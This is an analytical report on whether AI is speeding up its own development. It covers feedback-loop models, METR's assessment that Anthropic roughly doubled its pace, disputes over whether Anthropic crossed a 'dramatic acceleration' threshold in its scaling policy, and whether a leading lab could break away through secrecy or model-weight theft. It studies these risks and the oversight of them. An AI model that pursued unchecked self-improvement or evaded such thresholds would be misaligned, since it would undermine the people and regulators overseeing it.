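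If a lab doubles its training efficiency, its model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should rise by about 4.5 points, based on the past relation between training compute and ECI scores. If r is 1, the better model must then double the lab's research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which means about 15% more effort for each ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

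They estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling training efficiency would raise research effort by about half, which is not enough to keep the loop going by itself.

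The calculation is very rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker. But the threshold of 15% depends on r being 1. If r were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would be about 8% and the same 9% would be just enough. The strength of the loop also changes as models improve. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger, and they don't rule out it crossing the threshold soon. Chan and colleagues cite this analysis when they write that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

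Even if the loop crossed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cut that step's compute to zero, the run would be only twice as efficient, and progress would stall until AI could improve the other step too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs.

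An acceleration could also be narrow. The feedback loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms, while a lab's sales depend on what its models can do for customers. The models might get much better at optimizing training without improving as much at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. But they might also discover something of general use, such as a way to learn efficiently after training ends, which would spread the gains to other kinds of work.

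Money provides a slower feedback loop. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, so a lab might speed up even if its software loop is too weak to sustain itself. More of this money currently comes from investors, who are betting on future growth, than from revenue, so the belief that AI will improve itself helps to finance attempts to make it do so. Local opposition to data centres works against this loop, and at least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

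Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would need to be a little less than twice as strong.

The estimate of how much AI helps researchers could account for much of this difference. In a survey by METR, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If these figures replace Anthropic's fourfold gain in the same calculation, the loop has to become about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Both the METR and Anthropic figures are people's own estimates of their productivity, so we can't tell from them whether Naam or Cunningham and colleagues are closer to the truth.

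Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's post on his blog, calls himself agnostic and thinks the case depends on many assumptions. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) summarizes Naam's case as four claims: AI still automates only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should produce less of a speed-up than the last, further acceleration would take ever more compute and money, and there is no sign of an acceleration yet. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic did find an acceleration, which counts against the last claim.

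Smith also describes a model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, since ideas also get harder to find when r is 1.2. The outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the research workforce grows.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where, by his account, models went from unreliable sums in 2023 to solving one of the field's most famous open problems. He argues that in both fields a tireless system can collect many easy results that people have missed. If he is right, the feedback loop could suddenly become much stronger within a generation or two of models, and its average strength over the past two years would be a poor guide to its future strength. But a mathematician can check a proof without a large computer,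 while an AI researcher often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, so the comparison is weakest where compute is scarce.

Naam's estimate and the papers by Chan, Cunningham and their colleagues all predate METR's November report, so they don't use its findings. Cunningham and colleagues' analysis is dated September, but METR's *Notes* list a summary of it from 22 July 2026.

### How an explosion could unfold

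People who agree about r may still disagree about whether an "intelligence explosion" is coming, because they define it differently. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. Chan and colleagues use it to mean that years of progress take months or less. This report's definition only requires progress to keep speeding up.

The difference can be hard to see in the simple equation. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the doubling times add up to about 41 months even with infinitely many doublings. Taken literally, the equation means that the software would become infinitely good within that time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford calls this singular growth and explains why it is much harder to achieve than such equations imply.

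The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a lab has to build one system before that system can help with the next. Ord calls the time it takes to build each system the generation time. The software can become infinitely good by some date only if the lab completes infinitely many generations before then. If the generations take 1 year, half a year, a quarter and so on, they all fit into two years. But if they take 1 year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, and there is no singularity however much each generation improves on the last.

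Growth can still speed up without a singularity. If a measure of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, it's growing faster than any exponential. But even if the pattern continues, it won't reach infinity on any date. Ord thinks this kind of growth is far more likely than a singularity, because generation times seem very unlikely to shrink to nearly zero.

A frontier training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. With r at 1.2, the fifth doubling would already have to take less than three months. To keep accelerating, a lab would then need much bigger gains from each run, faster runs, or improvements that don't require a new run, such as further post-training of the same model. Some changes to the software around a model take only seconds to try, but Ord expects their benefits to run out quickly if the model itself stays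 the same.

He considers it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Growth starts out exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, the generation time shrinks and growth keeps speeding up. When the generation time can't shrink any further, growth settles into a new exponential at machine speed. Finally it levels off as the software approaches a ceiling. The ceiling could come from the laws of physics, or much earlier from the type of chip, the design of the model, or a lack of data about some part of the world.

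Most of these models are about efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not necessarily in intelligence. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because a lab could also use that labour to make its AI more intelligent. Measures of capability can also be misleading. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, could in principle become infinite. But that would only show that the model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, and it might still be bad at learning new kinds.

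Ord also shows that, without the simple equation, you can't tell from returns over a limited period whether growth will reach a singularity. A lab could therefore measure an r above 1 for several years without knowing how the process would end. But a lab could get far ahead of its rivals without a singularity. Its fast phase would have to last long enough, and it would have to keep its advantage after growth levelled off, when rivals heading for the same ceiling could catch up.

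## Measuring the speed-up inside the labs

Every estimate of the feedback's strength depends on how much AI already speeds up research, and until recently outsiders mostly had to rely on the labs' own claims about this. The best evidence now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI. However, METR studied only Anthropic, which removed much of the evidence from the public version.

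### What METR could see

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, internal documents on research that AI had done by itself, and figures on training compute, the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They worked only from these records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

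A lab can use a model in its research long before customers see it, so METR recorded when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* that three of the newest, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. METR found that the internal models make a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible than a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. From the public models alone, one could still argue for the single jump. The blogger thezvi goes further than METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and thinks the internal models rule out a single jump.

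METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. METR alone decided on the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still tell readers which conclusions depended on the removed evidence.

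### About twice the earlier rate

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Earlier estimates were lower. Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and 1.7 times in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR's figure therefore depends a good deal on a few recent models.

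The estimate is also less certain than its interval suggests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. But the AECI has no natural unit, so METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. If the hardest tasks are much harder than the rest, solving them counts for more points and recent progress looks faster. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

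Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only a correction. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the wider comparison less informative.

The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. Suppose its models normally gain 12 points a year but gained only 10 a year in that period. A recent gain of 19 points a year is then 1.9 times the baseline, but only about 1.6 times the normal rate.

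METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team thought the true figure was about two, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. They relied partly on non-public evidence. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

All these figures come from well-specified tasks that software or a language model can grade. METR warned that progress on "messy" tasks might not have sped up as much, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Even in programming, work that passes a test may not be useful. In March 2026 METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. Similarly, the agents that wrote poor papers on the NeurIPS questions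 had done the engineering well.

A doubling also doesn't amount to an intelligence explosion, since Anthropic might stay at its new pace. METR thinks there is a significant risk of further acceleration, because it saw no sign that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would seriously limit progress in the next twelve months. But METR changed its view of these bottlenecks several times as more data came in, and says it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

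### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A lab can improve its models by training them with more compute. But compute that grows at a steady rate should add to the scores at a roughly steady rate, so it could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. METR had figures on training compute for many parts of the process, and says it is confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

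If so, progress from better methods must have sped up by more than total progress. Suppose half of the earlier yearly gain came from larger training runs and half from better methods. If the gain from larger runs stays the same, better methods have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total.

Better methods can have causes other than AI. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a study by Epoch AI, found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures. It seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR likewise thinks that other causes probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. One researcher at the company said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

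METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace and everything else adds 0.2 times. If the pace has risen to 1.3 times the old one, AI adds 0.24 times the old pace, and if it has tripled, AI adds 1.6 times. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure.

Karthik Tadepalli thinks that AI's share is below 50%. Ruling out training compute does not rule out the compute that researchers use for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. In Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), progress in software is proportional to

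(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Suppose both inputs are twice what they would otherwise have been. Progress is then twice as fast, but the extra labour alone would have made it only 1.46 times as fast. AI's direct share of the increase is therefore 46%.

If Anthropic added less research compute than Tadepalli supposes, AI's share of the increase is higher. One could also say that AI caused the whole increase, since the company bought the extra compute to keep up with its more productive researchers. But the distinction matters to a rival, because a lab with equally good AI tools and no extra chips would, by this formula, get less than half of the gain.

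METR found that AI mainly helped people do research rather than doing it for them. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Running more experiments can double a lab's pace even if people still choose all of them and interpret all the results. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to the main stages of training by itself. Staff described early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of training, and METR expects such work to become more important soon. But the speed-up METR measured is not evidence that Anthropic has automated its research.

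### Anthropic's response and the disputed threshold

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

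That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but it leaves readers dependent on METR's judgement. It also shows that Anthropic thinks rivals could copy at least some of what is speeding it up. Anthropic has conflicting interests, so it is hard to guess which way the redactions might bias the public version. The company was preparing to sell shares in November, and evidence of rapid progress might attract investors, but it could also show that the company had crossed one of its own safety thresholds.

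Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The dispute over whether the company has crossed that threshold is largely about whether AI has made research twice as fast. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

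METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. After reading the November assessment and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. McCandlish did not answer this directly, but promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

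Cotra's reading fits METR's central estimate, but the plausible range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether she is right or to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A company that has to act only once it is sure the speed-up exceeds 2 could keep finding reasons to wait. For such a rule to work, a regulator would have to say in advance which measure counts, which years are the baseline, and what happens when the range includes the threshold.

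### From twelve times to less than two

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly by clicking on emoji.

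But even if the figure of 12 were right for some tasks, the company as a whole would speed up much less. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, with 50 spent writing code and analysing data and 50 spent waiting for training runs and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times as fast, that work takes about 4.2 hours, but the rest still takes 50. The whole project then takes 54.2 hours, which is only about 1.85 times as fast as before.

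This is Amdahl's law again, and the result depends heavily on how much of the work AI speeds up:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that work goes 6 times faster | If it goes 12 times faster | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.71 times | 1.85 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3 times | 3.75 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 4 times | 5.7 times | 10 times |

If AI helps with half of the work, raising the speed-up on those tasks from 6 to 12 times makes the whole project only about 8% faster. Staff can therefore report that their productivity has doubled in a few months while the company's pace of progress hardly changes. The overall speed-up of 1.85 times in this example is close to METR's 1.9 only because the example assumes that AI helps with half of the work. Nobody has published the true share, and it may differ a lot between teams.

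People might also honestly report a gain of 12 times if AI makes experiments so much easier that researchers run many they would once have skipped. Doing all of them by hand might take 12 times as long. But the experiments people used to skip were often less promising, so 12 times as many experiments won't produce 12 times as many useful results.

### Why surveys of staff are weak evidence

In a May 2026 review, METR had already objected to Anthropic's use of surveys. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based this partly on a survey of how employees used Opus 4.6.

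METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the wording of the questions could affect the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a survey this small, a single answer can noticeably change the result.

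METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because its own tests had found that the model couldn't do research in key fields. Nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one of those fields, which also supported METR's judgment. But METR said Anthropic's report alone would probably not have convinced it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes clear that these conclusions did not cover the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

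The May review also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate the work. In November METR dated the start of Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, four months before the February risk report. Some of that early acceleration probably had causes other than AI, but a survey about whether AI could replace researchers would not have detected any part that came from AI helping them.

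In February, Anthropic used its employees' answers to argue that AI could not yet do their jobs, but by October employees' answers suggested an enormous speed-up. METR gave both sets of answers little weight, whichever conclusion they supported. The same doubts apply to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, which Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. They also apply to the lower survey figures that bring the result closer to Naam's.

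METR recommended larger samples, neutral wording and more detailed answer options. These would reduce some errors, but people would still have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. A controlled trial avoids this by letting some people use AI and asking others to work without it. METR ran such trials with software developers, but by 2026 it could no longer get reliable results from them. Many developers refuse to work without AI, and they use it so differently now that the time spent on a task is no longer a good measure, as Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research*. METR thinks AI's effect on productivity is improving, but is looking for another way to measure it.

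### AI-written code, Claude's share of research and OpenAI's "research intern"

The share of code that AI writes is easy to report but is a poor measure of speed-up. Alphabet, for example, says that AI generates half of the new code at Google. That figure doesn't show how long people would have taken to write the code, how much time they spend checking it, or whether they would have written it at all. If coding takes up a fifth of the time in a research project, having AI write all the code instantly would make the project only 1.25 times as fast.

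Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, covers more than code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI to rate how much of the company's AI research Claude does. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, Mint reports in *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. On more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction.

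"Leads" here means that Claude can do most of a task after a general instruction while a person supervises, which is less independence than the word suggests. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes the company as saying that Claude does not work fully autonomously on any measured part of its AI research. So the index does not contradict METR's finding that AI mostly assists. Claude's share of the work may also be larger than its share of the progress, because the quarter of tasks it leads may include few of the decisions that determine how good the next model is.

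An AI's share of research tasks can even rise without the AI replacing any human work. Suppose people lead 99 tasks and Claude leads one. If the company then gives Claude 34 extra tasks that nobody had thought worth doing, an index that counts tasks this way would rise from 1% to 26% (35 of 134), even if people still did everything they did before. This could matter a great deal at Anthropic. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that more than 30,000 agents are doing research and engineering there at any one time.

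Still, the index has advantages over polls. Anthropic can repeat the same measurement every few months, and it believes other labs could apply the method to their own data and have outsiders validate the results. Anthropic also proposed that labs track how much compute they devote to AI research. That would help answer Tadepalli's question about how much of a speed-up comes from AI and how much from extra chips.

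In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. This definition doesn't require the system to learn on the job or gradually need less supervision, though the word "intern" may suggest both. OpenAI also says it is making "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

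A system that meets the definition of an intern could speed up the company's research a lot or hardly at all. It might do several days' work overnight, but the results might then wait a week for a free researcher or for enough chips to test them at scale. To show how much the system speeds up research, OpenAI would have to let outsiders compare how fast its models, including unreleased ones, improved before and after the company began using it.

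## Checking whether the leader pulls away from its rivals

METR found that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace, but it studied no other lab, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away. If OpenAI and Google sped up just as much, the order of the three would stay the same. Showing that one lab is pulling away requires evidence about at least two labs over a long enough period to see whether the gap between them is growing. It also requires deciding whether to measure that gap in time or in capability.

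### A lead in months and a lead in capability

Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader, meaning it can do now what the leader could do four months ago. Now suppose the leader doubles its rate of progress. The table shows their capabilities a year later, measured in months of progress at the old rate.

| What the follower does | Gap in capability | Time since the leader was at the follower's level | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
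|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles its rate on the same day | 4 months of old progress | 2 months | 2 months |
| Doubles its rate four months later | 8 months of old progress | 4 months | 4 months |
| Keeps its old rate | 16 months of old progress | 8 months | 16 months |

In the second case, both labs eventually progress at twice the old rate, and the follower still reaches each point four months after the leader. That lag now equals eight months of progress at the old rate. In the third case, the leader makes 24 months of old-rate progress in a year and the follower makes 12, so the gap grows from 4 months of old-rate progress to 16.

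In the third case, the two ways of measuring the lag in time also give different answers. Published figures usually count the time since the leader had the follower's current abilities, because nobody can observe a future date. If only the leader has sped up, such a figure understates how long the follower would need to catch up.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index, the ECI, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score rises about 5 points in 4 months, about 9 in 8 months and about 19 in 16 months. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and its GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, are about 19 points apart.

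A steady lead of four months is not a breakout, even if the gap in capability grows, because the follower still reaches each level four months later and the gap shrinks once growth slows. But the leader might use its advantage during those four months to do something the follower can't undo.

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …* criticizes it for ignoring open-weight models, which the critic expected to stay about a year behind the leader. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's creators, replied that a model that far behind would be irrelevant during an intelligence explosion. The critic objected that if a model is frightening in early 2028, an equally capable open model will be frightening in early 2029.

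Both can be right, because the open model could still help someone make a weapon while being far too weak to compete with the leader's newest system. But when the critic asked for evidence that a year would be too long, Kokotajlo answered that this follows from how fast AI improves in his scenario, so someone who doubts that speed has no reason to accept his conclusion.

### Whether improvements stay inside one project

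Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008, in blog posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

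Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. By 1962 Engelbart understood that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools hadn't made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

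Yudkowsky thought Hanson had left out "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought recursivity and the way early wins make later ones easier together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea. He saw no reason why early wins should help an AI more than they help a team of people with good tools.

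Yudkowsky accepted all the conditions Hanson had listed that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. A large gap is more likely if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is less likely if competitors buy inputs from one another, since the winner's suppliers then gain too, or if they can learn what the others are doing. Hanson thought information leaks were the main reason the gains from farming and industry spread more widely than those from some earlier breakthroughs. By contrast, our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth.

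Yudkowsky replied that competitors share less when they want different things and think the first to succeed will win everything. Engelbart could show the mouse to fellow scientists, but an AI project might not show its methods to a rival whose aims it feared. If he is right, labs that believe in a breakout will keep more secrets, which makes a breakout somewhat more likely.

The history of language models since then mostly fits Hanson's view. Even large insights have spread, such as how to train models to reason step by step, which several labs copied within months. But this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because his argument is about what happens when a lab's own AI does most of its research, and no lab has reached that point.

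### Using the leader's newest model to build the next one

Parker Whitfill, who worked on the main study of the compute bottleneck, suggests that recursive self-improvement might even help followers. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to train its own GPT-9, having spent far less on research than OpenAI because it didn't have to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill asks how OpenAI could legally or technically stop competitors from using GPT-8 this way.

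The follower saves money this way, but it doesn't automatically take the lead. Suppose OpenAI uses each model internally for three months before selling it, and both companies need the same time to build a GPT-9 with GPT-8's help. The follower then finishes three months after OpenAI, however good GPT-8 is. To finish first, it needs more compute, better people or luck. It also needs a strong model of its own to build on, or enough chips to train one, because GPT-8's customers get its answers but not its parameters.

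The obvious reply to Whitfill is that OpenAI could keep GPT-8 for itself. It could instead sell weaker general models, models that excel at one narrow job, or products its AI has made. It could also limit how much each customer uses a model, so that nobody can rent a large research workforce. Labs already take some steps like these. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its models so that competitors can't train on it, and Anthropic limits what its strongest models will do in frontier AI research.

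Labs also restrict access to models for security reasons, which can keep rivals from using them. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google offered its newest model first to people who defend computer systems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved.

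But a model that a lab keeps to itself brings in no sales, and the lab needs money for chips. As long as several labs depend on selling their best models, followers can use them as Whitfill describes. His argument would fail if a lab thought a model was worth more for research than for sale, and had enough money to go without the sales.

### Distillation, copied ideas, hiring and theft

Rivals can also learn from the leader in other ways. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether these are enough for a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power to keep up. This handicap is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho points out that a method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

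Distillation passes this test best. Ho guesses that it lets a lab match a stronger model with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It works less well for very small models. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks their makers had in mind than on other work.

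Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling Claude. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of Claude's output, while about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. But Nathan Lambert writes on Interconnects that distillation contributed at most a little to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which he calls clearly the strongest open model at the time. He credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training environments. If he is right, blocking distillation would slow Moonshot only slightly.

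A follower can also copy the leader's ideas, from published papers or just by learning that something is possible. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, from limited public information within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, other labs built their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

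But copying takes time. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of release, it might need three months to train a model, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the research. The leader can also copy the followers, especially if they publish their models.

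Researchers who change jobs bring unpublished knowledge, including which ideas failed. They move both to and from the leading lab, but the richest labs can pay more. Ho estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Hiring from the leading lab might also become less useful to its rivals if AI takes over the research, because fewer people there would know its methods in detail.

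If the leader's security is poor, a rival could steal the parameters of a model the leader has never released and get all of its abilities at once. But a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of the model to do research. The leader can then pull ahead again unless the rival steals another model or gets more chips.

Ho concludes that trailing labs probably can't make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute, though he says his evidence is limited. In April 2026 he thought AI's help with research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. He expected it to matter more within a few years, because a lab with more chips can run more AI systems that do research. The capability gap could then grow even if the ratio between the labs' compute stayed the same.

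### How labs can speed each other up

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows how to combine a lab's own feedback with what it learns from others. For a single lab, he calculates a reproduction number,

R = χa/σ.

Here a is how strongly a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. Some of that gain is lost in testing, training and integration, and χ is the fraction that remains. σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If a is 2, χ is 0.5 and σ is 1.25, then R is 0.8. A discovery that puts the lab one unit ahead of its expected path leaves it 0.8 units ahead after one round of development and 0.64 after two, and the advantage eventually shrinks to almost nothing. If R is above 1, the advantage grows instead.

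For several labs, Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix. Suppose there are two identical labs. Each has a reproduction number of 0.8, and an improvement at one also produces 0.3 as much improvement at the other. These figures are invented for illustration. The matrix is

| | From lab A | From lab B |
|---|---|---|
| To lab A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| To lab B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the factor by which the two labs' improvements eventually grow each round. Here it is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Because this is above 1, the labs accelerate together, although neither would alone.

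One can follow a discovery at lab A from round to round. This simplifies Burtsev's equations, in which time is continuous:

| Round | A's gain | B's gain | Both together | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.21 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.13 |

The total grows by 10% a round, but A's lead halves because it changes by a factor of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so there is an explosion without a breakout. If each lab had a reproduction number of 1.2, it could accelerate alone, but a transfer of 0.3 would still shrink the lead by 10% a round. The lead would grow by 10% a round if the transfer were only 0.1. Between identical labs, a breakout therefore requires a lab's own feedback to exceed the transfer by more than 1.

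Real labs differ, which makes a breakout easier. If A's own number is 1.2, B's is 0.8 and the transfer is 0.3 in both directions, both labs accelerate. But B eventually gains only about half as much as A, so A's lead keeps growing.

Secrecy can also slow the lab that practices it. If lab A in the first example kept all its improvements to itself, the largest eigenvalue would fall from 1.1 to 0.8. Neither lab would then accelerate, because A would no longer benefit from what B built on A's discoveries.

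Burtsev simulates similar cases with three labs. When the labs share little and the leader starts exactly at the threshold, their capabilities gradually drift apart. When they share a lot, they get from broadly competent AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the closed labs, even though the open labs each start below the threshold and put in 20% less research effort. However, Burtsev chose the numbers to show what could happen, and nobody has measured how much of an improvement at one lab reaches another, so the model can help an analyst decide what to find out but can't establish whether a breakout is likely.

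### How long leaders have lasted

Direct evidence comes from the record of which model was best at each time. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

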